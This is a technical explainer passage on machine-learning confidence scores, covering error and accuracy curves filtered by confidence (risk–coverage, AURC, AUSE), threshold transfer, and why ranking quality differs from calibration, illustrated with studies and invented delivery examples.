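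The software combines the answers of five trained networks. It uses the most confident answer, but a sufficiently confident 2+ or 3+ from any network takes precedence, because a patient whose HER2-positive cancer is missed could go without a suitable drug. The combined networks graded 80.8% of 412 test cores correctly. The cores, discs of tissue about a millimetre across, came from 245 patients, none of whom had contributed to training, and each grade made up a quarter of the set.

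For the confidence score, the researchers left dropout on at a rate of 70% and ran each core 256 times. They then divided the output confidence by the spread:

score = S/s.

S is the software's confidence in its answer with dropout switched off, and s is the standard deviation of the confidence across the 256 runs. This score is the ratio S/s, so it can rank cases differently from the plain reciprocal, 1/s. An answer with S = 0.95 and s = 0.08 scores 11.9, just ahead of one with S = 0.57 and s = 0.05, which scores 11.4. The plain reciprocal would put the second answer well ahead, at 20 against 12.5.

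Each grade had its own threshold: 12.1 for grade 0, 16.2 for 1+, 11.6 for 2+ and 21.2 for 3+. Shen and colleagues chose these on separate validation data, aiming to exclude more than 30% of the errors while keeping as many correct answers as possible, and applied them unchanged to the test cores. Accuracy on the retained cores was 84.9%. Accuracy in distinguishing the lower two grades from the upper two rose from 92.5% to 94.8%.

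The thresholds rejected 30.4% of the errors and 7.2% of the correct answers. Because most answers were correct, the two percentages correspond to the same number of cores. The counts below are reconstructed from the published percentages.

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retained | 309 | 55 | 364 |
| Rejected | 24 | 24 | 48 |
| All cores | 333 | 79 | 412 |

Half of the 48 cores the software rejected had been graded correctly. The other 24 were errors, still far more than the nine or so expected among 48 cores picked at random. The laboratory has to regrade two cores for each error it catches, which is worthwhile if a wrong grade is much worse than losing a few minutes of a pathologist's time. But 55 of the 79 errors passed the thresholds.

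A more lenient set of thresholds rejected 20.2% of the errors and 3.6% of the correct answers, or 16 wrong answers and 12 right ones. The rejected group therefore had a slightly higher proportion of errors, but the software accepted eight more errors.

This is respectable evidence that the score ranks predictions well, since the thresholds were fixed in advance and the test patients were new to the networks. It is little evidence about calibration. The study doesn't group the cores by score and compare each group's accuracy with a stated probability, and it couldn't do so directly because the score isn't a probability. A score of 12.1 means only that the output confidence was 12.1 times the spread. Its practical meaning also varies across the four grades, since a score of 15 is enough to accept a 2+ but too low to accept a 3+.

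Shen and colleagues also varied the dropout rate. At rates below 70%, the software caught fewer errors, which they attribute to too little randomness, leading to underestimated uncertainty. Another possible explanation is that less dropout generally produces smaller spreads and higher scores, so if the thresholds stayed the same, fewer cores would fall below them even if the ranking hadn't changed. At rates of 95% or more, the software rejected many more correct answers. Making more than 256 runs added little benefit.

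It also isn't clear how much of the result comes from the spread. The numerator, S, is already a confidence score and needs only a single run, but the main results don't include a test of S alone. *Robust quantum dots charge autotuning using neural network uncertainty* compared a spread-based score, 1 − 2s from repeated runs of a Bayesian network, with a score from one run of an ordinary network, based on how far its output lay from 0.5. On one of its three data sets, the single-run score removed 59.6% of the errors by setting aside 8.4% of the inputs, while the spread-based score removed 48.5% by setting aside 9.5%. The paper found no benefit from the spread on the other two data sets either. *Globally scalable glacier mapping by deep learning matches expert delineation accuracy* likewise found almost identical results from dropout runs and ordinary output probabilities.

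The quantum-dot researchers sometimes had too few errors in their validation data to measure calibration reliably, so they tuned the threshold and did not adjust the score. Their rule counted one accepted error as equal to five rejected inputs. By that rule, the HER2 thresholds are well worth using, since rejecting 48 inputs counts the same as 9.6 errors and removes 24.

### Spreads reported as percentages

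A score between 0 and 1 is easily written as a percentage. *Automatic photoacoustic monitoring of perinatal brain hypoxia with superior sagittal sinus detection* (Jiang, Graham and colleagues, 2025) reports "a confidence score of 94.06%" for a system that detects oxygen shortage in the brains of newborn piglets. The abstract also reports a sensitivity of 85.2% and a specificity of 93.3%, which, unlike the confidence score, are shares of cases that the system classified correctly.

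Their system uses a neural network to find a large vein at the top of the brain in an image made with laser light and ultrasound, then averages the estimated oxygen saturation over a small region around that vein. To measure uncertainty, the researchers made 400 runs per image, varying both the dropout and the wavelengths of light given to the network. The standard deviation, s, of the resulting saturation averaged 2.97 percentage points over the data set. They defined confidence as 1 − 2s, which gives an average of 94.06%.

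The 400 runs varied where the network placed the region but used the same method to convert light absorption into oxygen saturation, so they shared any error in that method. A separate test shows how large the other errors were. Experts marked the vein by hand, and the researchers tuned the region's shape and position to match blood samples, but the mean squared error was still about 120. That is a typical error of 11 percentage points, nearly four times the average spread. Some of this error may come from the blood readings, since the analyser was designed for human haemoglobin. Even so, "94% confidence" describes how little the answer moved when the network was disturbed, and a reader could easily mistake it for the chance that the reading is correct.

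Hao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-based classification of clinically significant prostate cancer on biparametric MRI*, used the variance, s², instead of the standard deviation. Their network classified each slice of a prostate scan by whether it showed clinically significant cancer, and they ran it 50 times per slice with dropout on. The largest possible variance for outputs between 0 and 1 is 0.25, when half the runs give 0 and half give 1, so they defined confidence as 1 − s²/0.25, or 1 − 4s². They accepted answers with a confidence of at least 0.8.

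That cut-off corresponds to a spread of 0.22. Under the quantum-dot formula, 1 − 2s, the same spread gives a score of only 0.55, and a cut-off of 0.8 would require a spread of 0.10 or less. A threshold taken from another paper is therefore only meaningful with that paper's formula.

The filter separated correct from incorrect answers far better than the HER2 thresholds did. It retained 1,861 of 2,303 slices (80.8%), and 94.6% of the retained answers were correct, compared with 79.3% before filtering. Only 65 of the 442 rejected answers were correct. The researchers chose the cut-off through repeated experiments and had no separate test group, so the result may be somewhat optimistic. They warn that the 94.6% applies only to the retained slices.

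Only 15% of the rejected answers were right. The question had two possible answers, so reversing every rejected answer would have made 85% of them correct. The final probability for each slice was the average of the 50 outputs. If the software used the usual 50% cut-off, it always chose the answer with the higher probability, and such answers should be right more than half the time. The probabilities for this group were therefore badly wrong, even though the spread was excellent at identifying the group.

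### Other conversions

Some conversions measure a spread relative to other spreads. *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Lead ECG Reconstruction from Lead I*, which describes a model that reconstructs missing heart traces, divides the spread of 1,000 dropout runs at each moment by the largest spread in the same patient's trace. The stated purpose is to allow comparison between patients, but the division removes much of the relevant information, because each patient's least certain moment gets a value of 1 whether the runs disagreed slightly or wildly. The division preserves the order of moments within a trace but may change the order across patients.

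*Application of deep learning towards automated electromyographic wave classification for neuromonitoring*, a study of nerve signals recorded during thyroid surgery, converts each spread to a percentile. The researchers fitted a bell curve for each predicted class to the spreads the model produced on training data, and they report where a new spread falls on that curve. A value of 0.9 means the spread is larger than about 90% of those expected from training. They call the result "calibrated uncertainty", but it is calibrated only against other spreads, so the values would stay the same if the model's errors all doubled and its spreads did not change.

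Answers that are letters instead of numbers have no standard deviation, so a different score is needed. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) put each multiple-choice question to a language model about 20 times and used one minus the normalised entropy of the answers. Entropy is zero when all the answers agree and highest when they are spread evenly over the options. For a question with four options, plus a category for unusable replies, an 18-to-2 split scores 0.80, even though 90% of the answers agree. The researchers accurately describe the score as a measure of answer stability.

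*Confidence-guided cryo-EM map optimisation with LocScale-2.0* describes software that sharpens three-dimensional maps of molecules. The developers compared the dropout spreads with the actual prediction errors and found that the spreads were systematically too small. They therefore added a step, adjusting the spreads to match the observed errors before building a confidence score from them.

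## Building and reading error and accuracy curves filtered by confidence

To build a filtered curve, researchers take test cases with known answers and follow five steps:

1. Run the model on every test input and record each prediction's score and error.
2. Sort the predictions from most to least confident.
3. Compute the average error over all of them.
4. Drop the least confident prediction, or the least confident few per cent, and recompute the average on the rest.
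5. Repeat until almost nothing is left, then plot the averages.

The table does this for eight invented deliveries, sorted by reciprocal-spread score. Each row's last two columns describe the orders that remain after the dispatcher drops every order below that row.

| Order | Spread s (minutes) | Score 1/s | Error (minutes) | Retained fraction | Average error of retained orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
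| A | 1 | 1.00 | 2 | 12.5% | 2.0 |
| B | 1.25 | 0.80 | 1 | 25% | 1.5 |
| C | 2 | 0.50 | 3 | 37.5% | 2.0 |
| D | 2.5 | 0.40 | 6 | 50% | 3.0 |
| E | 4 | 0.25 | 4 | 62.5% | 3.2 |
| F | 5 | 0.20 | 5 | 75% | 3.5 |
| G | 8 | 0.125 | 9 | 87.5% | 4.3 |
| H | 10 | 0.10 | 10 | 100% | 5.0 |

The curve is the last column, read from the bottom up. With all eight orders, the average error is 5.0 minutes. Dropping H lowers it to 4.3, dropping G as well lowers it to 3.5, and it keeps falling until it reaches 1.5 with only A and B left. Dropping B then raises it to 2.0, because B had a smaller error than A.

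### Threshold or retained fraction

The horizontal axis can show either the threshold that a score must pass or the fraction of predictions that pass it.

Doubling every spread in the table halves every score but leaves the predictions, their errors and their confidence ranking unchanged. A threshold of 0.40 then retains only orders A and B, with an average error of 1.5 minutes, instead of orders A to D, with an average error of 3.0. The new scores therefore look twice as good at 0.40 when error is plotted against the threshold. The two sets of scores give identical curves when error is plotted against the retained fraction, because that fraction depends only on the order of the scores. For the same reason, these curves can't show whether the spreads are the right size.

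The threshold axis is still useful because orders arrive one at a time. The dispatcher can't sort next week's orders and take the best three-quarters, so the software needs a threshold to compare each new score with. *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* (Hayta, Laus and colleagues, 2026) has a good example of such a plot, for a model that recognises spoken commands. It puts the threshold on the horizontal axis and plots both the accuracy of the retained predictions and the fraction retained.

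### Accuracy above a confidence threshold

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) give a well-known early example of the threshold version in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. They trained networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and tested them on a mixture of digits and letters. The networks could answer only with a digit, so they got every letter wrong, and a good confidence score should be low for the letters. Confidence was the largest probability the network gave any digit. The researchers raised a confidence threshold from 0 to 1 and plotted the accuracy of the answers above it.

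Lakshminarayanan and colleagues expected accuracy to rise steadily with the confidence threshold, since answers with at least 90% confidence should be right more often than answers with at least 80%. Networks sampled with dropout had low accuracy even at high thresholds, because they gave some wrong answers with high confidence. Ensembles of separately trained networks did much better. The paper proposed that, if confidence is well calibrated, a user can trust the model's answers above the threshold and hand the other cases to a person or a simpler model. It did not argue that a rising curve shows that confidence is well calibrated.

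*Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues, 2020) argues that these plots don't compare models fairly. At a threshold of 0.9, a less confident model might retain a fifth of its answers and a more confident one three-fifths. The less confident model then looks more accurate partly because it is scored on fewer and easier questions. Changing only a network's temperature, which sharpens or flattens its probabilities, changes how many answers pass.

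Their remedy is to reject the same number of cases from each model, which they say makes the curves "less sensitive" to temperature. Some sensitivity can remain when there are more than two classes, because changing the temperature can change the order of inputs by confidence. For example, an input with class probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 has higher confidence than one with 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26. At a temperature of 0.5, the confidences become 0.51 and 0.63, so the order reverses.

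### One construction, several names

Different fields arrived at nearly the same plot and named it separately.

| Name | Horizontal axis | Vertical axis |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy–confidence curve | Confidence threshold | Accuracy of retained predictions |
| Accuracy–rejection curve | Number or fraction rejected | Accuracy of retained predictions |
| Risk–coverage curve | Fraction retained | Error rate, or another average loss, of retained predictions |
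| Sparsification plot | Fraction removed | Error of retained predictions, often root-mean-square |
| Confidence curve | Usually fraction removed | Error of retained predictions |

Most of these curves are older than the deep-learning example. Ashukha and colleagues trace the accuracy–rejection curve to 2009 work by Nadeem and others, and *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) credits the risk–coverage curve to El-Yaniv and Wiener in 2010. The idea of letting a classifier decline to answer goes back at least to Chow's 1957 paper on character recognition. Sparsification plots are common in computer vision, and chemists tend to use the term "confidence curves".

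"Coverage" in this literature means the retained fraction. It has nothing to do with interval coverage, the share of true values that fall inside stated intervals. "Selective risk" is the average loss on what the model retains:

selective risk = (total loss on retained predictions) / (number of retained predictions).

The loss can be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the error in minutes, or any other quantity the user wants to keep small.

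### The flat line and the oracle

A falling curve needs a reference curve for comparison, and *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (Nemani, Biggio and colleagues, 2023) describes two.

One curve comes from scores assigned at random. Rejecting orders at random leaves a random sample of the original set, so the expected average error stays at 5.0 minutes whatever fraction is retained. The curve for a single random ordering will fluctuate around that average, most near the end, where few orders remain.

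The other is the oracle curve, which sorts predictions by their actual errors and drops the worst first. For the eight deliveries, its values are 5.0, 4.3, 3.5, 3.0, 2.5, 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0. The reciprocal-spread curve matches it except when five, four or one of the deliveries are retained, so this invented score is very good.

Nobody can use the oracle in practice, because it requires the answers. No score should be expected to reach it either. Because individual errors depend partly on luck, even a model whose stated uncertainties are exactly right will fall short of the oracle. (Another reference curve, simulated from the stated uncertainties themselves, does bear on calibration.)

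### Areas under and between the curves

To compare many methods, researchers reduce each curve to one number. The area under the risk–coverage curve, or AURC, is

AURC = ∫₀¹ R(φ) dφ,

where R(φ) is the selective risk at retained fraction φ. With a finite test set this is just the average of the points on the curve. For the deliveries it comes to 3.06 minutes, against 2.85 for the oracle and 5.00 for random scores. Nemani and colleagues also define two differences:

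- AUSE, the area between the actual curve and the oracle, is 0.21 here. Lower is better.
- AURG, the area between the random line and the actual curve, is 1.94. Higher is better.

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets the AURC as an estimate of the average loss of a user who picks the retained fraction uniformly at random. A real dispatcher doesn't pick it at random. A dispatcher with time to check a tenth of the orders cares about the curve at 90% retained, and may prefer a score with a worse total area if it is better at that point.

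The area also gives some predictions far more weight than others. Order A is in all eight averages, including the one that contains only A, while order H is in only one. An extra minute of error on A adds 0.34 to the AURC, about 22 times as much as an extra minute on H. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) criticizes how heavily this weights confident failures. It proposes dividing the retained errors by the total number of predictions, so that the curve shows how often an undetected error occurs over the whole workload. The area under this new curve is called AUGRC, and in it an error on A counts eight times as much as one on H.

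### Why accuracy improves the area

The same paper derives a formula for the AUGRC that shows how much of it comes from the model's accuracy rather than its confidence score:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a · (1 − a) + ½(1 − a)².

Here a is the accuracy over all cases, and AUROC, as before, is the chance that a correct answer scores higher than a wrong one. With an AUROC of 0.8, a model that is right 80% of the time has an area of 0.052, and one that is right 90% of the time has an area of 0.023. The area more than halves with no improvement in ranking. A model with 95% accuracy and random scores has an area of 0.025, which is lower, and so better, than the 0.036 of a model with 80% accuracy and an excellent AUROC of 0.9.

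AUSE still depends on the size of the errors, even though it measures the distance to the oracle. If every error in the delivery table were half as large, the actual curve, the oracle and the gap between them would all halve. AUSE would fall from 0.21 to 0.11 without any change in how the orders are ranked.

Xiang, Barnes and colleagues (2023) found this pattern in models that estimate distances from a single photograph, in *Measuring and Modeling Uncertainty Degree for Monocular Depth Estimation*. They compared one of their own models with an earlier method, LDU, on street scenes (KITTI) and indoor scenes (NYU). The rank correlation in the table is Spearman's, which compares the order of the uncertainties with the order of the errors and ignores their sizes.

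| Data set | Model | Root-mean-square error (metres) | AUSE | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | LDU | 3.08 | 0.326 | 0.670 |
| KITTI | Xiang and colleagues | 2.55 | 0.235 | 0.678 |
| NYU | LDU | 0.40 | 0.126 | 0.312 |
| NYU | Xiang and colleagues | 0.48 | 0.153 | 0.310 |

On each data set, the two models have almost equal rank correlations, but the more accurate model gets a better AUSE. That is Xiang and colleagues' model on the street scenes and LDU indoors. Both models also get a better AUSE indoors than on the street scenes, simply because indoor errors are smaller in metres, even though their rank correlations are less than half as high there. Xiang and colleagues recommend reporting the rank correlation when models differ in accuracy.

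Comparing AUROC across classifiers has its own difficulty. Each model makes different mistakes, so each AUROC measures success at a different task, and Ashukha and colleagues conclude that the values aren't directly comparable. The trouble mostly disappears when accuracy is equal. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) proves that, for two models of the same accuracy, one has the better risk–coverage curve throughout exactly when it has the better ROC curve throughout. (The ROC curve is the plot whose area is AUROC.)

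The area is still a reasonable measure of a whole system, since a dispatcher who wants few late deliveries should prefer the more accurate model. But a paper that attributes a smaller area to a better confidence score needs to show that higher accuracy didn't cause it.

### Reading the shape

Every point on a filtered curve is an average over everything above the cut, which can hide a group of high errors in the middle of the score range. In the delivery table, order D has an error of 6 minutes, more than E or F, although its score is higher than theirs. The curve still falls at every step, from 3.5 to 3.2 to 3.0 to 2.0. Dropping an order lowers the average whenever its error is larger than the average of the orders that remain, so the curve falls when D is dropped as long as D's error is above the average of A, B and C.

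With one order this is bad luck. If D stood for 500 orders to a newly added district, the dispatcher would trust the model more on orders it predicts badly. An easy way to detect this is to sort the predictions into bands of confidence and show the average error within each band in a second plot.

The most selective end of the curve, usually on the right, needs the most caution because it often gives the most impressive number and always rests on the fewest cases. If a classifier makes no mistakes on its 20 most confident answers, the true error rate could still be as high as 14%, using the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard calculation for counts, at 95% confidence. With 300 answers and no mistakes, the bound is 1%. A smooth curve doesn't reduce this uncertainty, because neighbouring points share nearly all their cases and chance affects them in similar ways. Authors should therefore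 print the number of retained cases along the axis and draw error bars.

Hayta and colleagues show how quickly the uncertainty can grow as the required accuracy rises. They trained each version of their speech model five times and looked for the threshold that retained the most test samples at a required accuracy. For an ordinary network, the share of all samples that the model both retained and classified correctly was 96.5% ± 0.6 points at a required accuracy of 99%, and 88.4% ± 2.4 points at 99.9% (margins are two standard deviations across the five runs). For one of the alternatives, the margin grew from 1.2 to 14.1 points. These margins reflect only variation between training runs, since all the runs used the same test samples.

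Wieczorek, Daun and colleagues (2025) ran into the same limit with models that answer questions about images, in *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction*. Their results became noisy when they allowed fewer than about one error in 200 answers, because single overconfident mistakes or mislabelled test questions began to affect the results.

### What a falling curve is good for

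If the curve falls on fresh data, the dispatcher can reject or refer the least confident orders and know roughly how much this lowers the average error on the rest. In the delivery table, referring a quarter of the orders lowers it from 5.0 to 3.5 minutes. The referred orders still need estimates. If an experienced colleague makes them with an average error of 6 minutes, the average over all eight orders is (6 × 3.5 + 2 × 6)/8 = 4.1 minutes. The dispatcher can decide whether that improvement justifies two manual estimates without knowing whether a spread of 3 minutes corresponds to a typical error of 3 minutes.

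Requiring a very low error rate can greatly reduce the share of questions a model can answer. One conventionally trained model in the study by Wieczorek and colleagues was 78.6% accurate when it answered every question. With the best confidence threshold for the test set, it could answer 63% of the questions at an error rate of 5%, but only 32% at 1% and 22% at 0.5%.

Choosing "the best threshold for the test set" is a weakness, as the researchers acknowledge. They used the test answers to choose the threshold so that they could compare methods at exactly the same error rate, and Hayta and colleagues did the same. A user doesn't have those answers, so they have to choose the threshold on earlier data and hope that it works on new data.

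### Do thresholds hold on new data?

Confidence thresholds chosen on validation data to reach a target error rate mostly achieve that rate on test data from the same source. Wieczorek and colleagues checked this separately by setting thresholds on validation data and measuring the error rate on test data. VQAv2 contains questions about photographs, and NLVR2 contains true-or-false statements about pairs of images. The ranges cover every combination of model and training method they tried.

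| Target error rate | Test error rate on VQAv2 | Test error rate on NLVR2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.37–0.67% | 0.33–0.90% |
| 1% | 0.77–1.23% | 0.77–1.17% |
| 5% | 5.10–5.30% | 4.43–4.93% |
| 10% | 10.00–10.43% | 9.20–9.87% |

The misses are small in absolute terms, but at the strictest target the worst error rate was nearly double what the user had asked for. At the 5% target, every combination's error rate was slightly too high on VQAv2 and slightly too low on NLVR2, probably because of how the questions happened to be split between validation and test. The HER2 thresholds of Shen and colleagues also met their target on new patients.

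Users who need more than a low observed error rate can add a safety margin when choosing a confidence threshold. *ShiftGuard* (2026), on image classification, fixes a short list of candidate thresholds before looking at any calibration labels. For each candidate, it counts the retained cases and the errors among them in a separate calibration set, then computes a Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the true error rate. The bound is stricter than for a single threshold, to account for the number of candidates. The procedure picks the threshold that retains the most cases among those whose bound is below the target. If none qualifies, it accepts nothing and returns "not certified".

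*LEC* (2025) also sets a threshold on calibration data and then freezes it, but its guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets and test cases, so an unlucky calibration set can still give too lenient a threshold. The guarantee assumes that calibration and test cases are exchangeable, meaning roughly that shuffling them together would make no difference. The guarantee in *ShiftGuard* likewise doesn't extend to arbitrary changes in the data.

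Results are mixed when the data do change. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) set thresholds for language models on one benchmark of factual writing and applied them to another. Error rates roughly matched the targets, but the trade-off between error and retention was worse than on the original benchmark.

*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) reduced the number of frames a model saw from each video from 18 to 6. A confidence threshold set using 18 frames gave an error rate of 9.4% with 18 frames and 9.3% with 6, but the share of questions the model answered fell from 63.7% to 53.7%. The error rates match so closely partly by luck, since there were only about 18 errors with 18 frames and 15 with 6.

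In *CHASE* (2026), thresholds meant to retain 80% of cases retained a different fraction when the test data came from a mechanism missing from training. Comparing error rates at different retained fractions would be unfair, so the paper compares methods at a standard 80% retained and also shows the full curves.

A related warning applies to thresholds that choose between two diagnoses rather than decide whether to answer. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) studied models that detect pneumonia in children. Tuning the threshold on validation data raised balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on sick and healthy children, by 0.090. Tuning it on the test answers would have added another 0.083, so validation data gave only about half of the possible gain.

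The dispatcher can monitor the retained fraction without waiting for deliveries to finish. If a threshold that used to pass three-quarters of the orders suddenly passes half, something about the orders or the model has changed. A steady fraction is weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because errors can grow while the scores stay the same, and the dispatcher can only detect that from completed deliveries.

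## Why a falling error curve does not show calibration

*Reliability-aware short-term roll prediction for unmanned surface vehicles* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls a ship-roll model "well-calibrated" based on a plot of predicted against actual roll angles. Darker points mark more confident predictions, and they lie closer to the line of perfect prediction.

These scores come from a classifier instead of repeated sampling. The classifier divides roll angles from −15° to 15° into 40 bins, each 0.75° wide, and gives every bin a probability. Another part of the network predicts the angle itself. The confidence is the probability of the bin that contains the predicted angle, so anyone with the data could check it. When the confidence is 80%, the ship's actual roll should fall in that bin 80% of the time.

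Li and colleagues didn't report that count, and their plot of mean error in ten bands of confidence can't replace it. A confidence of 80% doesn't correspond to any particular number of degrees of error, so the plot has no line that a calibrated model should follow. If the software had squared every confidence, turning 90% into 81% and 50% into 25%, the points would have moved left, but error would still have fallen as confidence rose.

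The training method gives a specific reason to want the count. The network learns to give a bin 100% when the true angle lies at its centre, and to split the probability equally with the neighbouring bin when the angle lies at the edge. If angles fall evenly within the bins, a network that learned these targets perfectly would choose the right bin every time with an average confidence of only 75%. The real network can't predict the roll perfectly and could be overconfident or underconfident, and a falling error line doesn't show which.

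The same paper contains a much better test of calibration, which compares stated percentages with observed frequencies. Li and colleagues built intervals by adding up the most probable bins until they reached a chosen total, then counted how often the true angle fell inside. Their 80%, 90% and 95% intervals contained it 81.5%, 89.5% and 94.0% of the time, while the 80% intervals from two rival methods contained it only 68.6% and 63.6% of the time. Li and colleagues' three figures are averages, though, with standard deviations of 24, 19 and 14 percentage points, so coverage must have been far too low in some of the results behind them.

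*PRESCRIBE*, the model of how cells respond when researchers disturb their genes, raises the same problem with a different score. Its confidence score combines how well the training data support a prediction with how much the cells' responses are likely to vary. Its "accuracy" is the correlation between predicted and measured changes in gene activity. The paper lists the rank correlation between confidence and accuracy under "calibration quality" and takes a rising plot as a sign that the score is well calibrated overall.

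Much of the method is about ranking predictions by reliability. During training, a penalty pushes the model to match the order given by a reference measure of reliability, and according to a theorem in the appendix, the score preserves that order under certain conditions. The researchers also checked that discarding predictions doesn't improve the results by itself. Removing a random 10% left the average correlation almost unchanged, at 0.583 compared with 0.584. This control supports the claim that the score ranks predictions usefully.

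The appendix also reports the expected calibration error, which summarizes the gap between confidence and performance and should be zero. It was 0.31, 0.50 and 0.41 on the three data sets. Two versions of a rival method did worse on all three, so *PRESCRIBE* has some basis for claiming better calibration than theirs. But errors this large are hard to reconcile with the term "well-calibrated", even if the rank correlations are the highest in the comparison.

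### One curve, many uncertainties

Doubling every spread in the table of eight deliveries left the filtered error curve unchanged, as would any other change that keeps the scores in the same order.

Suppose a test set has n predictions with confidence scores c₁ to cₙ. At a retained fraction of k/n, the curve shows the average error of the k predictions with the highest scores. Now replace every score c with g(c), where g is any strictly increasing function, which means that a higher input always gives a higher output. Then

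g(cᵢ) > g(cⱼ) exactly when cᵢ > cⱼ,

so the same k predictions still have the highest scores. Their errors are the same too, because g changes only the scores. The average error is therefore identical for every k, and so is the whole curve. (Tied scores stay tied, so any rule for breaking ties still works.) If the horizontal axis shows the threshold instead, the change stretches or squeezes the curve sideways but leaves its heights alone.

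Applying a strictly increasing function g to a model's uncertainties can destroy calibration. Suppose the model is calibrated, so that the predictions with stated uncertainty u have a root-mean-square error of u. After the change, those predictions have stated uncertainty g(u), but their root-mean-square error is still u. The new uncertainties are therefore calibrated only if g(u) = u for every u that the model gives. All sets of uncertainties that put the predictions in the same order, with the same ties, have the same filtered curve, but at most one of them is calibrated.

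Any statistic that uses only the order of the scores has this limitation, including areas computed from an error curve over retained fractions. *Relationship between prediction accuracy and uncertainty in compound potency prediction* notes that applying an increasing function to the uncertainties does not change their rank correlation with the errors. *Single-model uncertainty quantification in neural network potentials* (2023) warns that a method can get a high rank correlation even if it always gives low uncertainties where the errors are high.

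*Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression* (2024) groups AUSE, the area between a filtered curve and the oracle curve, with rank correlation, and groups calibration error with measures of whether the predicted distribution is right. But it also says that AUSE "tells us how wrong a model prediction is likely to be", which goes too far, because multiplying all of a model's uncertainties by ten would not change its AUSE.

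### Four models of the same deliveries

Suppose half of a dispatcher's orders are easy to predict, with a root-mean-square error of 2 minutes, and half are hard, with a root-mean-square error of 6 minutes. The errors in each half follow a bell curve centred on zero. Four models make the same predictions but attach different uncertainties to them. Each 95% interval is the prediction plus or minus 1.96 times its uncertainty, and all times are in minutes.

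| Model | Stated uncertainty, easy orders | Stated uncertainty, hard orders | Error, all orders | Error, most confident 75% | Error, most confident 50% | Mean squared z-score | True times inside 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 4.47 | 3.83 | 2.00 | 4 | 67% |
| B | 2 | 6 | 4.47 | 3.83 | 2.00 | 1 | 95% |
| C | 20 | 60 | 4.47 | 3.83 | 2.00 | 0.01 | 100% |
| D | 4.47 | 4.47 | 4.47 | 4.47 | 4.47 | 1 | 93% |

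The error over all orders is √((4 + 36)/2) = 4.47. At a retained fraction of 75%, models A, B and C keep all the easy orders and half of the hard ones, so the error is √((2 × 4 + 36)/3) = 3.83. Once only easy orders remain, the error is 2.00 and further filtering doesn't change it.

Models A, B and C are equally useful to a dispatcher who wants to know which orders to check by hand, but not to one who promises delivery windows. With model A, a third of the deliveries would miss their 95% window. With model C, none would, but a customer with an easy order would be given a 78-minute window, when model B's 8-minute window would be right 95% of the time. Pernot (2022), in *Prediction uncertainty validation for computational chemists*, found a real pair of models with identical curves, although one's intervals were up to eight times too wide and the other's were at most twice too wide.

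Model D, like Ben's rain forecasts, is calibrated but doesn't rank its predictions by likely error, so its curve is flat. (Its intervals contain 93% of the true times instead of 95% because a mixture of two bell curves isn't a bell curve.) A falling curve is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for calibration.

A model can have a falling curve, pass a check of average calibration, and still give the wrong uncertainty for every order. A fifth model, E, could give an uncertainty of 4.46 minutes for the easy orders, where the typical error is 2 minutes, and 4.48 minutes for the hard ones, where the typical error is 6. E ranks the orders exactly as B does, so it has the same falling curve, which depends only on 4.46 being less than 4.48. E also passes the average check, with a mean squared z-score of 1.00, because its overstated uncertainty for the easy orders offsets its understated uncertainty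 for the hard ones.

### When the score is a probability

A classifier's confidence is an estimate of how often it will be right, so a plot of accuracy against the confidence threshold gives some information about calibration.

Suppose a classifier is calibrated, and consider only the answers with a confidence of at least t. Among answers given with confidence p, a share p is correct. The accuracy of the whole group is therefore the average of p over the group:

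accuracy among answers with p ≥ t = average of p among those answers ≥ t.

If a classifier is calibrated, its accuracy on predictions with confidence of at least t must be at least t, because every confidence in that group is t or higher. If the accuracy above a threshold of 0.9 is only 80%, by more than chance can explain, the classifier isn't calibrated. Researchers can apply this test to any plot of accuracy against confidence threshold by drawing the diagonal where the two are equal and looking for points that fall below it by more than chance can explain.

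Points above it don't establish calibration. The table shows four classifiers that each give half their answers with 60% confidence and half with 90%.

| Classifier | Accuracy of 60% answers | Accuracy of 90% answers | Accuracy above a threshold of 0.6 | Accuracy above a threshold of 0.9 | Falls below the diagonal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 60% | 90% | 75% | 90% | No |
| Underconfident | 85% | 99% | 92% | 99% | No |
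| Overconfident on all answers | 50% | 80% | 65% | 80% | Yes |
| Overconfident on its 60% answers | 45% | 92% | 68.5% | 92% | No |

Each threshold includes answers whose confidence exactly equals it. The underconfident classifier passes by the widest margin and has the most impressive curve. Ana, the forecaster who gives rain a 60% chance before every wet day and 40% before every dry one, would also pass easily. She always gives 60% to the outcome she considers more likely, and that outcome always happens.

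The last classifier's miscalibration is less obvious. Its 60% answers are wrong more often than right, but accuracy at the 0.6 threshold also includes all the 90% answers, which raise the average to 68.5%. The average confidence of these answers is 75%, so plotting average confidence beside accuracy would expose the problem. For a calibrated classifier, the two lines coincide at every threshold.

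A similar one-sided test works for standard deviations. If a model is calibrated, the predictions with a stated uncertainty of t or less must have a root-mean-square error of at most t, because their mean squared error equals the average of their squared stated uncertainties, none of which exceeds t². Model A fails, since its orders with a stated uncertainty of 1 minute have a root-mean-square error of 2 minutes. Model C passes because the test can't detect overstated uncertainty.

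If the spread is supposed to describe the likely error, predictions with a reciprocal-spread score of at least c should have a root-mean-square error of at most 1/c. For example, predictions scoring at least 0.5 per minute should have an error of at most 2 minutes. Checking this requires the original scores. Plotting error against the retained fraction makes comparisons between models fairer, as the previous section explained, but it discards those scores.

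### What a calibrated model would show

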